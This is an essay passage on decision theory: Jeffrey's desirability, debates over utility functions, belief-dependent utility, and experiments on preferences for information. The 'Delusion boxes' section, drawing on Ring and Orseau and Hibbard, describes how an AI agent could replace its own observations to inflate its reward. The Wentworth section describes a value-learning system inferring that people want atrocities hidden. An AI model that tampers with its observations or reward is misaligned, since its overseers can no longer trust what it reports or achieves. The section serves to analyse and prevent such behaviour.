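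This does show that a utility model needn't be much more complicated than any other accurate model of a person. But critics in the discussion objected that we must already know what the person will do before we can assign the utilities, so the utilities add nothing to our predictions. In Nora's case, the model gives a utility of 1 to taking the mid-sized flat over the small one, the large flat over the mid-sized one, and the small flat over the large one. It fits her circular preferences perfectly, but only because we have already used her counting rule to work out what she will choose.

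## Should utility be assigned to the world or to what the agent believes about it?

The utility model in timtyler's argument fits any behaviour because it assigns utilities to actions. We learn more about a person from a function that assigns utilities to what she is trying to bring about, such as good health. But she can act only on what she believes about her health, so a theory of utility must also account for her beliefs.

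Suppose Lena is deciding whether to take a medicine. Her epistemic state, which is what she knows and believes, could matter in four ways:

- It could supply probability weights. If she is 90% confident of a cure, the value of a cure gets a weight of 0.9.
- It could form part of the description of outcomes. Being cured by a medicine she trusted would then be a different outcome from being cured by one she feared.
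- It could be something she cares about. She might pay to find out which illness she has, even if the answer made no difference to her treatment.
- It could provide a standard for correcting her preferences. What counts would then be what she would prefer if she knew what the medicine does.

Savage's theory uses only the first. How much room there is for the others depends on the more basic choice of whether utility is a function of the world itself, of the world as Lena describes it, or of her beliefs about it.

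### Desirability as an average

In Jeffrey's theory, value attaches to propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "It will rain" and "Lena recovers" are propositions, and so is "Lena takes the medicine". An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability, and calculated it as an average over the ways the proposition could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula as

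Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the different ways p could be true and P(pᵢ | p) is the agent's credence in each of them if p is true.

Suppose the medicine will either cure Lena, which is worth 10 to her, or harm her, which is worth −50.

| Confidence in a cure | Calculation | Desirability of taking the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) | 4 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) | −8 |

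If going without the medicine has a desirability of 0, she should take it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Her best choice changes at a confidence of about 83%. As with the walker and her umbrella, only her beliefs differ between the two cases.

Savage would reach the same totals, but his theory assigns utilities to final outcomes and expected utilities to acts. Jeffrey doesn't separate the two, because the value of any result can itself be an average. Suppose a quick recovery is worth 14 to Lena and a slow one 6, and she thinks them equally likely if the medicine works. A cure is then worth 10. If she learns that slow recoveries are three times as common as quick ones, a cure is worth only 8, although she likes each kind of recovery as much as before. We can always divide a proposition further, for example by how some coin would land, so Jeffrey's theory doesn't need outcomes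 that settle everything she cares about.

Jeffrey's theory also fits decisions as people see them. Savage requires states to be independent of the agent's acts. Someone wondering whether to give up smoking would naturally think about how long she will live, but that depends partly on whether she gives up, so Savage would have her consider how her body reacts to smoke instead. Jeffrey's theory lets her use the probability of a long life if she smokes and the probability if she stops. Unlike Savage's theorem, it doesn't require her to have preferences about impossible acts.

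Jeffrey replaces the independence axiom with a weaker condition called averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, the news that one or the other is true can't be better than both or worse than both. The Allais choices don't directly violate this condition.

### Complete worlds or familiar things?

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, draws on Jeffrey's theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). His target is a view he calls reductive utility, which combines three assumptions:

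- Beliefs are about worlds, each of which is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- Preferences assign a number to each world.
- A computer could calculate that number, as precisely as anyone liked, from a description of the world.

The first two assumptions require a lot of the utility function. If Lena cares about beauty, and a world is a list of particles and their positions, her utility function must include a way of detecting beauty in the list. The assumptions also imply that she cannot be uncertain about what is valuable once she knows all the physical facts.

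Demski objects that the third assumption excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We can write the history of the world as a row of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program that reads the row can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1, but if the row contains only zeros, it will search for ever, because no finite number of zeros shows that a 1 will never come.

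The agent can avoid this problem if it assigns values to events, which needn't describe the world completely. It then needs only a credence that it will ever push the button. For example, it might start with a credence of 50% that it will never push the button, 25% that it will on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on.

| Days without a push | Credence that it will never push | Expected utility |
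|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | −3.3 |
| 2 | 80% | −6 |
| 3 | 89% | −7.8 |

The agent can calculate every figure in the table, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete world. The agent can also see that pushing the button now would be worth 10.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately. He finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, and suggests that something like this could be true even of neurons. The recordings from monkeys are at least compatible with his suggestion, because the neurons responded to cues and offers, such as a chance of some juice, which are much more like events than complete worlds.

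In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that agents shouldn't have to define their preferences in terms of the latest physics, but doesn't think this is a reason to give up utility functions. An agent can assign utilities to the world as described in its own coarser terms, such as people and their welfare. Physics is then a more detailed theory of how those things behave.

Kosoy is also unconvinced by the button. Suppose a randomly chosen computer program pushes the button if it ever finishes running. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate the probability that such a program will finish, so the agent can't calculate its expected utility, even if it assigns values only to events. Kosoy adds that Jeffrey's theory gives only a hint about how an agent should revise its values when its picture of the world changes.

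Demski later admitted that he had set up a "false dichotomy" to illustrate several points at once. The two researchers disagree about the mathematics, but neither thinks an agent should assign utilities directly to particles. They seem right about people too, since people had preferences long before anyone knew what the world is made of.

### Wanting the real thing

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people care about more than their own picture of the world, even if utilities attach to the world as they describe it. The puzzle is that they care about latent variables, which they infer and don't observe directly. Lena infers from the light reaching her eyes that there is a tree in front of her, or that a smiling man is happy. She wants the man to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She may also hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life,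 although she will never find out.

Suppose Lena's brother is ill in another country, and she has three options.

| Option | Her brother's chance of recovery | Her later confidence that he has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 40% on average |
| Pay for a better hospital | 80% | 80% on average |
| Take a pill that convinces her he is well | 40% | 100% |

Suppose a woman can either pay for her sick brother's hospital treatment or take a pill that will make her believe he is well. She would take the pill if her utility depended on what she will believe, but pay for the hospital if it depended on his health. Either way, she uses her present beliefs to predict what each option will do, so those beliefs supply the probability weights even if she doesn't care what she will believe later.

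Some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what she wants. Her utility function makes sense only within her model of the world, although she means it to be about the world outside that model.

Wentworth adds that we can't learn such a function from behaviour alone, even if the person maximises expected utility perfectly. Her choices depend on her estimates of things, and we can't tell from them how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect. His practical concern is AI systems that try to learn what people want. Suppose a system asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. They will give a low rank to a world with mass graves in the news, but may not notice a massacre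 that the pictures leave out. The system could conclude that people want atrocities kept out of the news.

### Delusion boxes and experience machines

An artificial agent whose utility depended only on its observations would have a reason to take the equivalent of Lena's pill. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this argument in 2011 with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Suppose the box would give the agent a constant reward of 1, working without it brings 0.7 on average, and the agent isn't sure the box exists. Even in the worst case, where trying to use a nonexistent box earns 0 and working instead earns 1, the agent will prefer to try the box once it is more than about 77% confident that the box exists.

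Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to prevent self-delusion by calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the modelled environment. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

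Hibbard demonstrates the idea with a simple environment that has three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but each step has a 1% chance of a disruption, so the agent has to keep watching the first two to infer the third. It can overwrite its observations at any time. But its model implies that this would make its guesses worse without changing the third variable, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite them.

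Hibbard acknowledges that examples don't prove that every agent of this kind will avoid delusion. In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing by continuing to observe it. The designer also has to specify the agent's goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy works only if the model comes to contain something that matches John Smith and his health.

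Robert Nozick put a similar choice to human beings in 1974. His experience machine would give people whatever experiences they wanted, and once inside they would believe everything was real. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse. Philosophers have used the example mainly against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is valuable in itself. It also counts against Savage's reply to Aumann that a consequence is ultimately an experience. If Savage were right, a life in the machine and a life outside that felt the same would be the same outcome, and nobody could prefer one to the other.

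The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a more recent trend of doubting this argument. People may refuse the machine for reasons that have little to do with the value of reality. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, critics have suggested that people doubt the machine would work, recoil from the way Nozick describes it, feel responsible for their families, or prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency called status quo bias. To test for this bias, researchers have reversed the scenario, telling people that their present lives are simulated and asking whether they want to unplug. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, takes the results as further evidence that such biases affect people's answers.

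This weakens the case that most people value reality for its own sake. But one of the alleged distortions supports the claim that utility depends on more than experience. A mother who stays out of the experience machine because her children need her cares about how they really are, since inside it she would believe they were fine. A hedonist can set her reason aside because it concerns her children's good rather than her own, but utility in the modern sense covers whatever motivates her, so a decision theorist has to count it.

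### When the old categories disappear

An agent that assigns utilities to the contents of its model has a problem if it later adopts a model with different contents. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its model contains. Suppose an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states of the new model meet its goal.

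De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model back into the old model and using the old utilities. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. A computer program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make each model's predictions match the other's as closely as possible.

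The best translation the program found matches the two new end positions with the two old ones. It treats the new middle position as about equally likely to be either of the old inner positions. To show how the averaging works, the last column of the table adds a second utility function, which assigns 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the old positions from left to right.

| New position | Old position | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step to the right counts |
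|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computing power for large models. It also works best when the two models have nearly the same structure, which is when a crisis is least severe. He leaves open how humans reinterpret their values when their models change.

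Wei Dai took up that question in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house. Its utility function refers to everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, the function no longer receives the kind of input it needs, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks human values depend on everyday categories too, mainly oneself, other people and inanimate matter. In people's models, pain is like a label attached to a person, which a list of particles doesn't contain.

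People who learn physics can still make decisions. Dai thinks this is because they keep their old categories and use physics only as an extra tool for certain predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. He doubts that this will still work if people can one day make many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. He also suggests there may be no principled way to translate human values into the terms of physics, because evolution put people's models together haphazardly.

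In *Which values are stable under ontology*, a discussion on the same forum, one participant is more optimistic. People didn't stop valuing one another when they discovered that they are collections of atoms, so the participant concludes that real values survive any change of ontology. The example supports this only when the new model still contains the old thing under another description, and it doesn't cover things that turned out not to exist, such as ghosts. The participant also suggests defining values as whatever survives such changes, but this would make the claim true by definition.

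*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose we toss a bent coin many times and split the results into two halves. We can estimate the coin's bias from either half alone, and once we know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. Roughly, if a variable has both properties, any other model that explains the connection between the two halves must contain enough information to recover it. An agent that attached its goals to such variables could expect those goals to survive an improvement in its theories, provided the old theory had predicted correctly. This may help explain why people can still care about trees after learning chemistry. But people can also care about things that are of no use for prediction, and the conditions don't guarantee that those things will have counterparts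 in a new theory.

Even when a translation exists, there may be several. One commenter on Dai's post argued that the robot's problem has too many solutions, since many definitions of a coin in terms of particles would fit every coin it has ever collected. These definitions would differ only on unusual objects. Human categories have similar borderline cases, such as when a fetus becomes able to feel pain. If a person's old values don't favour one definition over another, she may have a family of utility functions under the new model, just as Nora has a range of exchange rates.

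People face a milder version of the problem when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered. Suppose Lena is 60% confident that a medicine will work and 40% confident that it will do nothing. She then hears that it might cause an allergic reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø in which she must keep the ratio between her original two probabilities. If she gives the reaction a probability of 10%, the other two become 54% and 36%. Some philosophers dispute this rule, and even if it is right, she must still work out how bad the reaction would be.

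### Why separate beliefs from values?

All these proposals assume that a person's preferences divide into beliefs and values. In an earlier post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Dai asked why they should. The division matters because people tend to think beliefs can be mistaken in a way that values can't, and anyone who proposes to correct a person's preferences by correcting her beliefs must tell the two apart.

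Dai points out that more than one division can fit the same preferences, as with the walkers who had different credences in rain but made the same choices. This also happens in Jeffrey's theory. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences which meet its conditions always fit some combination of credences and desirabilities, but they can fit several.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
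| First woman's credence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First woman's desirability | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Second woman's credence | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Second woman's desirability | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.33 |

The first woman thinks rain is most likely and the second thinks sun is, yet they rank all news in the same order. For example, the news that it will be rainy or sunny has a desirability of 0.93 for the first woman and 0.97 for the second, so both would rather hear that it will be cloudy.

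We construct the second woman by multiplying each of the first woman's credences by the matching desirability. The results, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, add up to 1, so they form a second probability function. We can therefore represent the first woman's preferences with two probability functions and no utilities, a point Dai credits to Vladimir Nesov. Averaging the two functions gives the second woman's credences, and dividing 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by those credences gives her desirabilities. The two women fail Elliott's test for sharing a psychology, because the first has a credence of 0.25 in both cloud and sun, while the second has 0.275 in cloud and 0.375 in sun.

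In the comments, Dai tentatively offers two speculative reasons why people might have ended up with separate beliefs and values rather than some other mixture. One is that it saves effort, because a person who learns something new has to update only one of the two. The other is that it makes communication easier, because people who start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values can trust one another's conclusions without exchanging all their evidence. The amygdala neurons that responded to either the probability or the size of a reward, but not both, are slight evidence of a separation, though only for juice rewards in trained monkeys.

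Another possibility is that values are themselves a kind of belief. In *Desire as Belief*, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) tried to refute a precise version of this idea, that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. If this were true, her beliefs would supply her values as well as her probability weights. Lewis was defending the view, named after David Hume, that people are moved entirely by their desires and use beliefs only to work out how to satisfy them.

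Suppose a woman is 50% confident that the council will build a bridge and 50% confident that the bridge would be good, and she considers the two questions unrelated. According to the thesis, her desire for the bridge has a strength of 0.5. Lewis also assumed that learning that something is true doesn't change how much she desires it. Now a reliable friend tells her that the council will build the bridge, or that it would be good, or both. This rules out one of four equally likely combinations, so her confidence that the bridge would be good rises to 2/3, and her desire should rise with it. If she then learns that the council will build the bridge, her confidence that it would be good falls back to 1/2. Her desire must fall too, which contradicts Lewis's assumption. Lewis concluded that the thesis is inconsistent with decision theory.

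In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject the assumption. On the usual interpretation, desirability in Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and a person learns little from news she already expects. Suppose surviving the day is 100 units better for someone than dying, and the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by her credences, is always 0. Then the more confident she is that she will survive, the closer the desirability of surviving is to 0.

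| Credence in surviving | Desirability of surviving | Desirability of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | −50 |
| 90% | 10 | −90 |
| 99% | 1 | −99 |

As she becomes more confident that she will survive, the desirability of surviving approaches zero. Surviving is still always 100 units better than not surviving, so her beliefs change only the zero of the scale.

Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless think the simple thesis is false. If Ann and Bob fall off a boat, a friend of theirs may be almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so according to the thesis the friend's desire to save Ann is close to 1. The friend may reasonably want to save both of them about twice as much, but her credence that this would be good can't exceed 1. The thesis fails because it treats goodness as all or nothing.

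Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already suggested that a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects it to be good. If she thinks it equally likely to have a goodness of 4 or 10, her desire has a strength of 7. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory, and Bradley and Stefánsson agree, as long as the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, propose another solution, in which how good something is depends partly on the agent's state of mind.

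As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, these theses concern only what rationality requires, and people often want things they believe to be bad. The theses therefore don't describe how people actually come to want things. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of Lewis's result, but suggest that his opponents could accept it and reply that it applies only to "hyper-idealised" agents. A real person doesn't update all her credences perfectly whenever she learns something, so her values might still be beliefs about what is good.

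## What if people care about what they know?

Suppose Lena has had a medical test, and the clinic can phone her with the result on Monday or Friday. She thinks good news and bad news are equally likely. Any treatment would start the following week, and none of her other plans depend on the result. If her utility depends only on her health, she should be indifferent between the two days, because she has a 50% chance of being ill either way.

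Many people would not be indifferent. Some would want the call on Monday, to end the suspense, and others would rather have four more days of hope. They care about what they know for its own sake, as well as for its use in making choices.

### Free information

In the standard theory, information is valuable only because it helps people make better choices. Torsell (2024) traces the history of this idea in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on who the jockey is, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a 1967 note. Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

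Good proved that if a person can make a free observation before she chooses, her expected utility is never lower than if she chooses straight away, and it is higher if some possible observation would change her choice. An example from Pettigrew (2024), *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, helps show why. A woman thinks three kinds of weather are equally likely, and her utilities are as follows.

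| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Going out is worth 7 on average and staying in is worth 8, so she stays in. Now suppose she can first find out whether it is raining. If it is, she stays in and gets 8. If it isn't, she goes out and gets 10 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 1/3 × 8 + 2/3 × 10 = 9.33, which is more than 8. Good's theorem concerns only what she should expect on average, so true information can still mislead her. On a windy day, she goes out after learning that it isn't raining and gets 6 instead of 8.

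In general, if E stands for the possible observations and A for the available acts, the theorem is

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E).

On the left, she picks the best act for each observation, while on the right she has to pick one act for all of them. She can always do as well as the right-hand side by ignoring what she learns.

The proof assumes that she learns something true, revises her credences in the standard way and then maximises expected utility. It also assumes that her acts don't affect which state of the world is actual. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that information can lower expected utility in games, where this last assumption may fail.

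The assumption that matters most for Lena is that an act has the same utility in a given state whether or not she knows the answer. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who can see a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know who the villain is and 3 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. If she chooses now, she picks the novel and gets 10. If she reads the summary first, she picks the biography and gets 6, so she should refuse the free information.

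She would enjoy the novel equally whether the villain is the butler or the doctor, but knowing which one it is spoils it for her. A commenter on the post suggested treating the novel with and without the summary as two different acts. That would preserve the theorem, but it makes her state of knowledge part of what she is choosing.

Someone might refuse free information because of her attitude to risk, so her refusal isn't conclusive evidence that she cares about her beliefs. Pettigrew notes that the theorem can fail in some rivals to expected utility theory, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, which allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

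### Hope and dread

In 1987 the economist George Loewenstein asked students what they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice. On average, they offered more for a kiss in three days' time than for an immediate one, presumably because they would enjoy looking forward to it. In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to include such feelings. Economists call the value of these feelings anticipatory utility.

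Let p be Lena's credence in good news, and let each day of waiting be worth f(p) to her. If the clinic phones on Monday, she spends the rest of the week certain of the result. If a day is worth 1 when she is certain of good news and 0 when she is certain of bad news, each day is worth 0.5 on average. If she waits, each day is worth f(0.5).

| Value of a day, f(p) | Call on Monday | Call on Friday |
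|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √p | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If a day is worth p² to her, even odds give her only a quarter of the pleasure of certainty, so she wants to know. If it is worth √p, even odds give her most of that pleasure, so she would rather wait. If it is worth p, she cares about her beliefs but doesn't mind whether she finds out or waits, because the hope she might gain on Monday balances the hope she might lose.

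A utility function over results alone can't represent a preference for either day, because the day of the call doesn't change Lena's chances of being well or ill. But she may be maximising expected utility over pairs of a belief and a result. If the call comes on Monday, she has an even chance of being well and sure of it, or ill and sure of it. If it comes on Friday, she has the same chance of being well or ill, but only after days of thinking the odds were even. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, applies the independence axiom to lotteries over such pairs and derives a utility function for them, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for prizes.

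This derivation requires preferences about some strange lotteries. One gives a 90% chance of being well to someone who thinks the chance is 50%. Nobody could knowingly choose this for herself, because she would then think the chance was 90%. Caplin suggests that someone else might arrange it, as a doctor could by withholding some of the facts. Otherwise he relies on thought experiments, as Savage did when his theorem required preferences about impossible acts.

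Using pairs also lets the value of hope depend on how things turn out. In Caplin's medical example, the utility of being well after living with credence p in being well is αp + (1 − α), and the utility of being ill is βp. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, waiting lowers Lena's utility by 0.25 if she is well, because she worried for nothing, and raises it by 0.15 if she is ill, because she had some hope. So she should take the call on Monday. If we swap the values of α and β, waiting lowers her utility by 0.15 if she is well and raises it by 0.25 if she is ill, so she should wait. Caplin thinks it more natural for α and β to be equal, in which case only a curved f can explain why she isn't indifferent. He adds that people often seem able to live with uncertainty about their health but not with bad news.

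Fear can also change what people do. Caplin models an idea from the psychologist Kim Witte, that frightening health messages make some people take precautions and others stop listening. In the model, fear is the risk of illness multiplied by how much attention a person pays to it, and taking a precaution increases her attention, say by 50%. If the precaution cuts her risk from 20% to 10%, her fear falls from 20 to 15. If it cuts her risk only to 16%, her fear rises to 24. A more alarming message would then make the precaution even less attractive, although taking it reduces her risk.

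Anticipation can also make a person's preferences change simply because time passes. Caplin mentions people who bet on a favourite to have more to look forward to. By the time the match starts, a bettor has already had the excitement, and might be glad to cancel a bet at poor odds. But if she had known she would cancel it, she couldn't have looked forward to winning.

### Early or late

The economists Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, had already described agents who distinguish between lotteries by when the uncertainty ends. They gave up von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that only the final chances matter, but kept the independence axiom for lotteries whose uncertainty ends at the same time. With one opportunity to learn something before the end, a simple version of their theory gives a lottery the value

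V = Σ P(k) × h(Σ P(i | k) × u(i)),

where k runs over what the agent might learn at the earlier date, i runs over the final results, and h is a function that may be curved. If h is a straight line, timing doesn't matter. If being well has a utility of 1, being ill has a utility of 0 and h(x) = x², a call on Monday is worth 0.5 to Lena and a call on Friday 0.25, just as before.

In this version, h depends only on the expected utility of what remains uncertain. If a sure prize and a gamble have the same expected utility, waiting for one is as good as waiting for the other. In Caplin and Leahy's theory, one wait can be better than the other, because someone may dread the gamble but feel calm about the sure prize.

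A taste for early knowledge is hard to distinguish from the practical benefits of having it. A worker who learns in January what she will earn in December can plan her spending. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish this benefit from the "pure psychic preference" in Kreps and Porteus's model, which concerns uncertainty about consumption itself.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, asked how strong this preference would have to be in models that economists use to explain stock-market returns. They calculated what share of consumption, now and in every later period, the person in the model would give up to have all uncertainty about her future consumption resolved the next month. The share was typically 25–30% in models where changes in growth tend to persist, and it was 7–10% if the changes didn't persist.

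Giving up a quarter of one's consumption for knowledge one can't use seems extravagant. Epstein and colleagues also argue that anxiety can't justify it within these models. Anxiety is presumably worse the longer people have to live with it, so they should become more willing to accept a given risk as the date of the result approaches, but the models rule out such changes of preference. A utility function can therefore fit market prices quite well and still describe poorly how much people care about knowing the future.

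### What other people expect

A person may also care about what she thinks other people believe. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on what the players believe as well as what they do. For example, suppose a passenger is deciding whether to tip a taxi driver she will never meet again. She loses 1 unit of utility for each dollar she tips and 1.5 units, from guilt, for each dollar by which her tip falls short of what she thinks the driver expects.

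| | She thinks he expects nothing | She thinks he expects $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tip nothing | 0 | −15 |
| Tip $10 | −10 | −10 |

A passenger tips her driver $10 if she thinks he expects it, and otherwise tips nothing. Tipping and not tipping can therefore each persist as a custom. Where drivers expect $10 and passengers know it, passengers pay, which confirms the drivers' expectation. The same happens where drivers expect nothing and passengers keep their money. If her payoffs depended only on the money, she would not tip under either custom.

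The evidence that people feel this kind of guilt is mixed. In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg reported that people who thought their partners expected more of them were more likely to cooperate in an experiment. But cooperative people may assume that others expect cooperation. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2010 by telling participants what their partners really expected, and found almost no relation between those expectations and how the participants behaved.

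### Who wants to know?

Experiments on information are easier to interpret when participants can't use what they learn. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, report three laboratory experiments with 1,182 people and two field studies with 1,226. In the first experiment, 700 people at the University of Michigan each had an even chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die at the start and hid it under a cup, so the result was already fixed, but they would not learn it until they had spent about 30 minutes on unrelated questions. In the meantime they could choose between two sources of clues about the result, neither of which could affect what they won.

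Across the five studies, between 11% and 30% of people avoided the most informative option. The studies focused mainly on partial clues, which can be skewed in either direction. A positively skewed source rarely gives good news, but its good news is reliable. With a negatively skewed source, it is the bad news that is rare and reliable. The table shows how one pair of such sources would change a participant's credence that she has won, and what each source would be worth under three versions of f.

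| Clue | Credence in a win afterwards | p² | √p | p³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100% or 0%, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positively skewed | 100% (one time in four) or 33% | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Negatively skewed | 0% (one time in four) or 67% | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| None | 50% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Most participants preferred positive skew. This counts against p², which makes the two skewed clues equally good, but not against √p or p³. On average, people were willing to pay more for positively skewed clues than for a full answer. Someone whose curve is √p would agree with that ranking, but would rather have no clue. To like the positively skewed clue best, a person would need a curve that is steep near 0, flatter in the middle and steep again near 1. Losing her last hope would then hurt a great deal, and she would especially enjoy becoming certain of good news.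 But an average across many people doesn't show that any one of them has such a curve.

In the field studies, the researchers offered genetic information about the risk of Alzheimer's disease and feedback on an intelligence test, and found the same preference for positively skewed information. A significant minority of the people who avoided the most informative option would accept positively skewed information. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that doctors and policymakers could inform some of these people by giving good news clearly and leaving bad news vague enough to preserve hope.

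People also avoid medical information they could use. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test before they have symptoms, although it is highly accurate. Untested people were optimistic about their health and planned for things like retirement as if they didn't have the disease. This fits the idea that people value hope. But it also suggests that they adjust their credences to suit themselves, unlike Lena, whose credence stayed at 50% until the clinic phoned.

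A utility function over beliefs and results rules out some patterns of choice, though it could fit almost any choice, as critics worry, if we were free to add more to the outcomes. Nielsen's *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information* described the same kind of uncertainty in two ways, as a lottery that takes place in stages and as information about a result. People preferred to delay its resolution when it came as a lottery and to speed it up when it came as information. They would pay for information in one case and pay to avoid it in the other. If their credences would have been the same at every moment under both descriptions, no single function of this kind can explain the reversal.

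Kreps and Porteus's theory has a similar problem. It implies that whether people prefer to learn gradually or all at once shouldn't depend on whether they are uncertain about a value or a probability. Yet most participants in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) chose to learn uncertain values gradually and uncertain probabilities all at once. The paper's explanation is that taking in information has a utility of its own. The experiments are strong evidence that people care about more than results, but they don't support any one belief-dependent utility function.

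### Neurons that respond to advance information

Monkeys also like to know what is coming. In 2009 the neuroscientists Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two targets that led to the same chances of a large or small drink of water a few seconds later. After choosing one target, the monkey saw a symbol that revealed which drink it would get, while the symbol that followed the other target gave no information. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative target. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded more strongly to the informative target than to the other one.

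If the brain has a common currency, it should be able to weigh this information against water. Tommy Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin reported in 2015 that monkeys would give up some water to find out sooner what they would get. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) responded both to the amount of water and to whether the option was informative, but they didn't combine the two into a single value. This counts against the idea that the OFC puts everything on one scale, though other OFC neurons did combine juice with the chance to look at pictures.

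In 2024 Bromberg-Martin, Ilya Monosov and colleagues found that people and monkeys traded off rewards against advance information in very similar ways. They also found that neurons in the monkeys' lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that influences dopamine neurons, tracked the total value of an option, including the value of the information. Activity there predicted the monkeys' decisions, and the habenula also influenced those decisions. The areas that send signals to the habenula mostly carried the components of that value separately. At least for small rewards a few seconds away, knowledge therefore seems to contribute to the same value signal as a drink does.

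A preference for advance information could come from a wish to be certain or from a wish to feel hopeful. Someone who only wanted certainty would be as eager to learn about a likely loss as about a likely gain. Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot tested this in 2018 by offering people the chance to learn lottery results while scanning their brains. People chose knowledge more often when they expected good news and ignorance more often when they expected bad news, and they were willing to pay to know or not to know.

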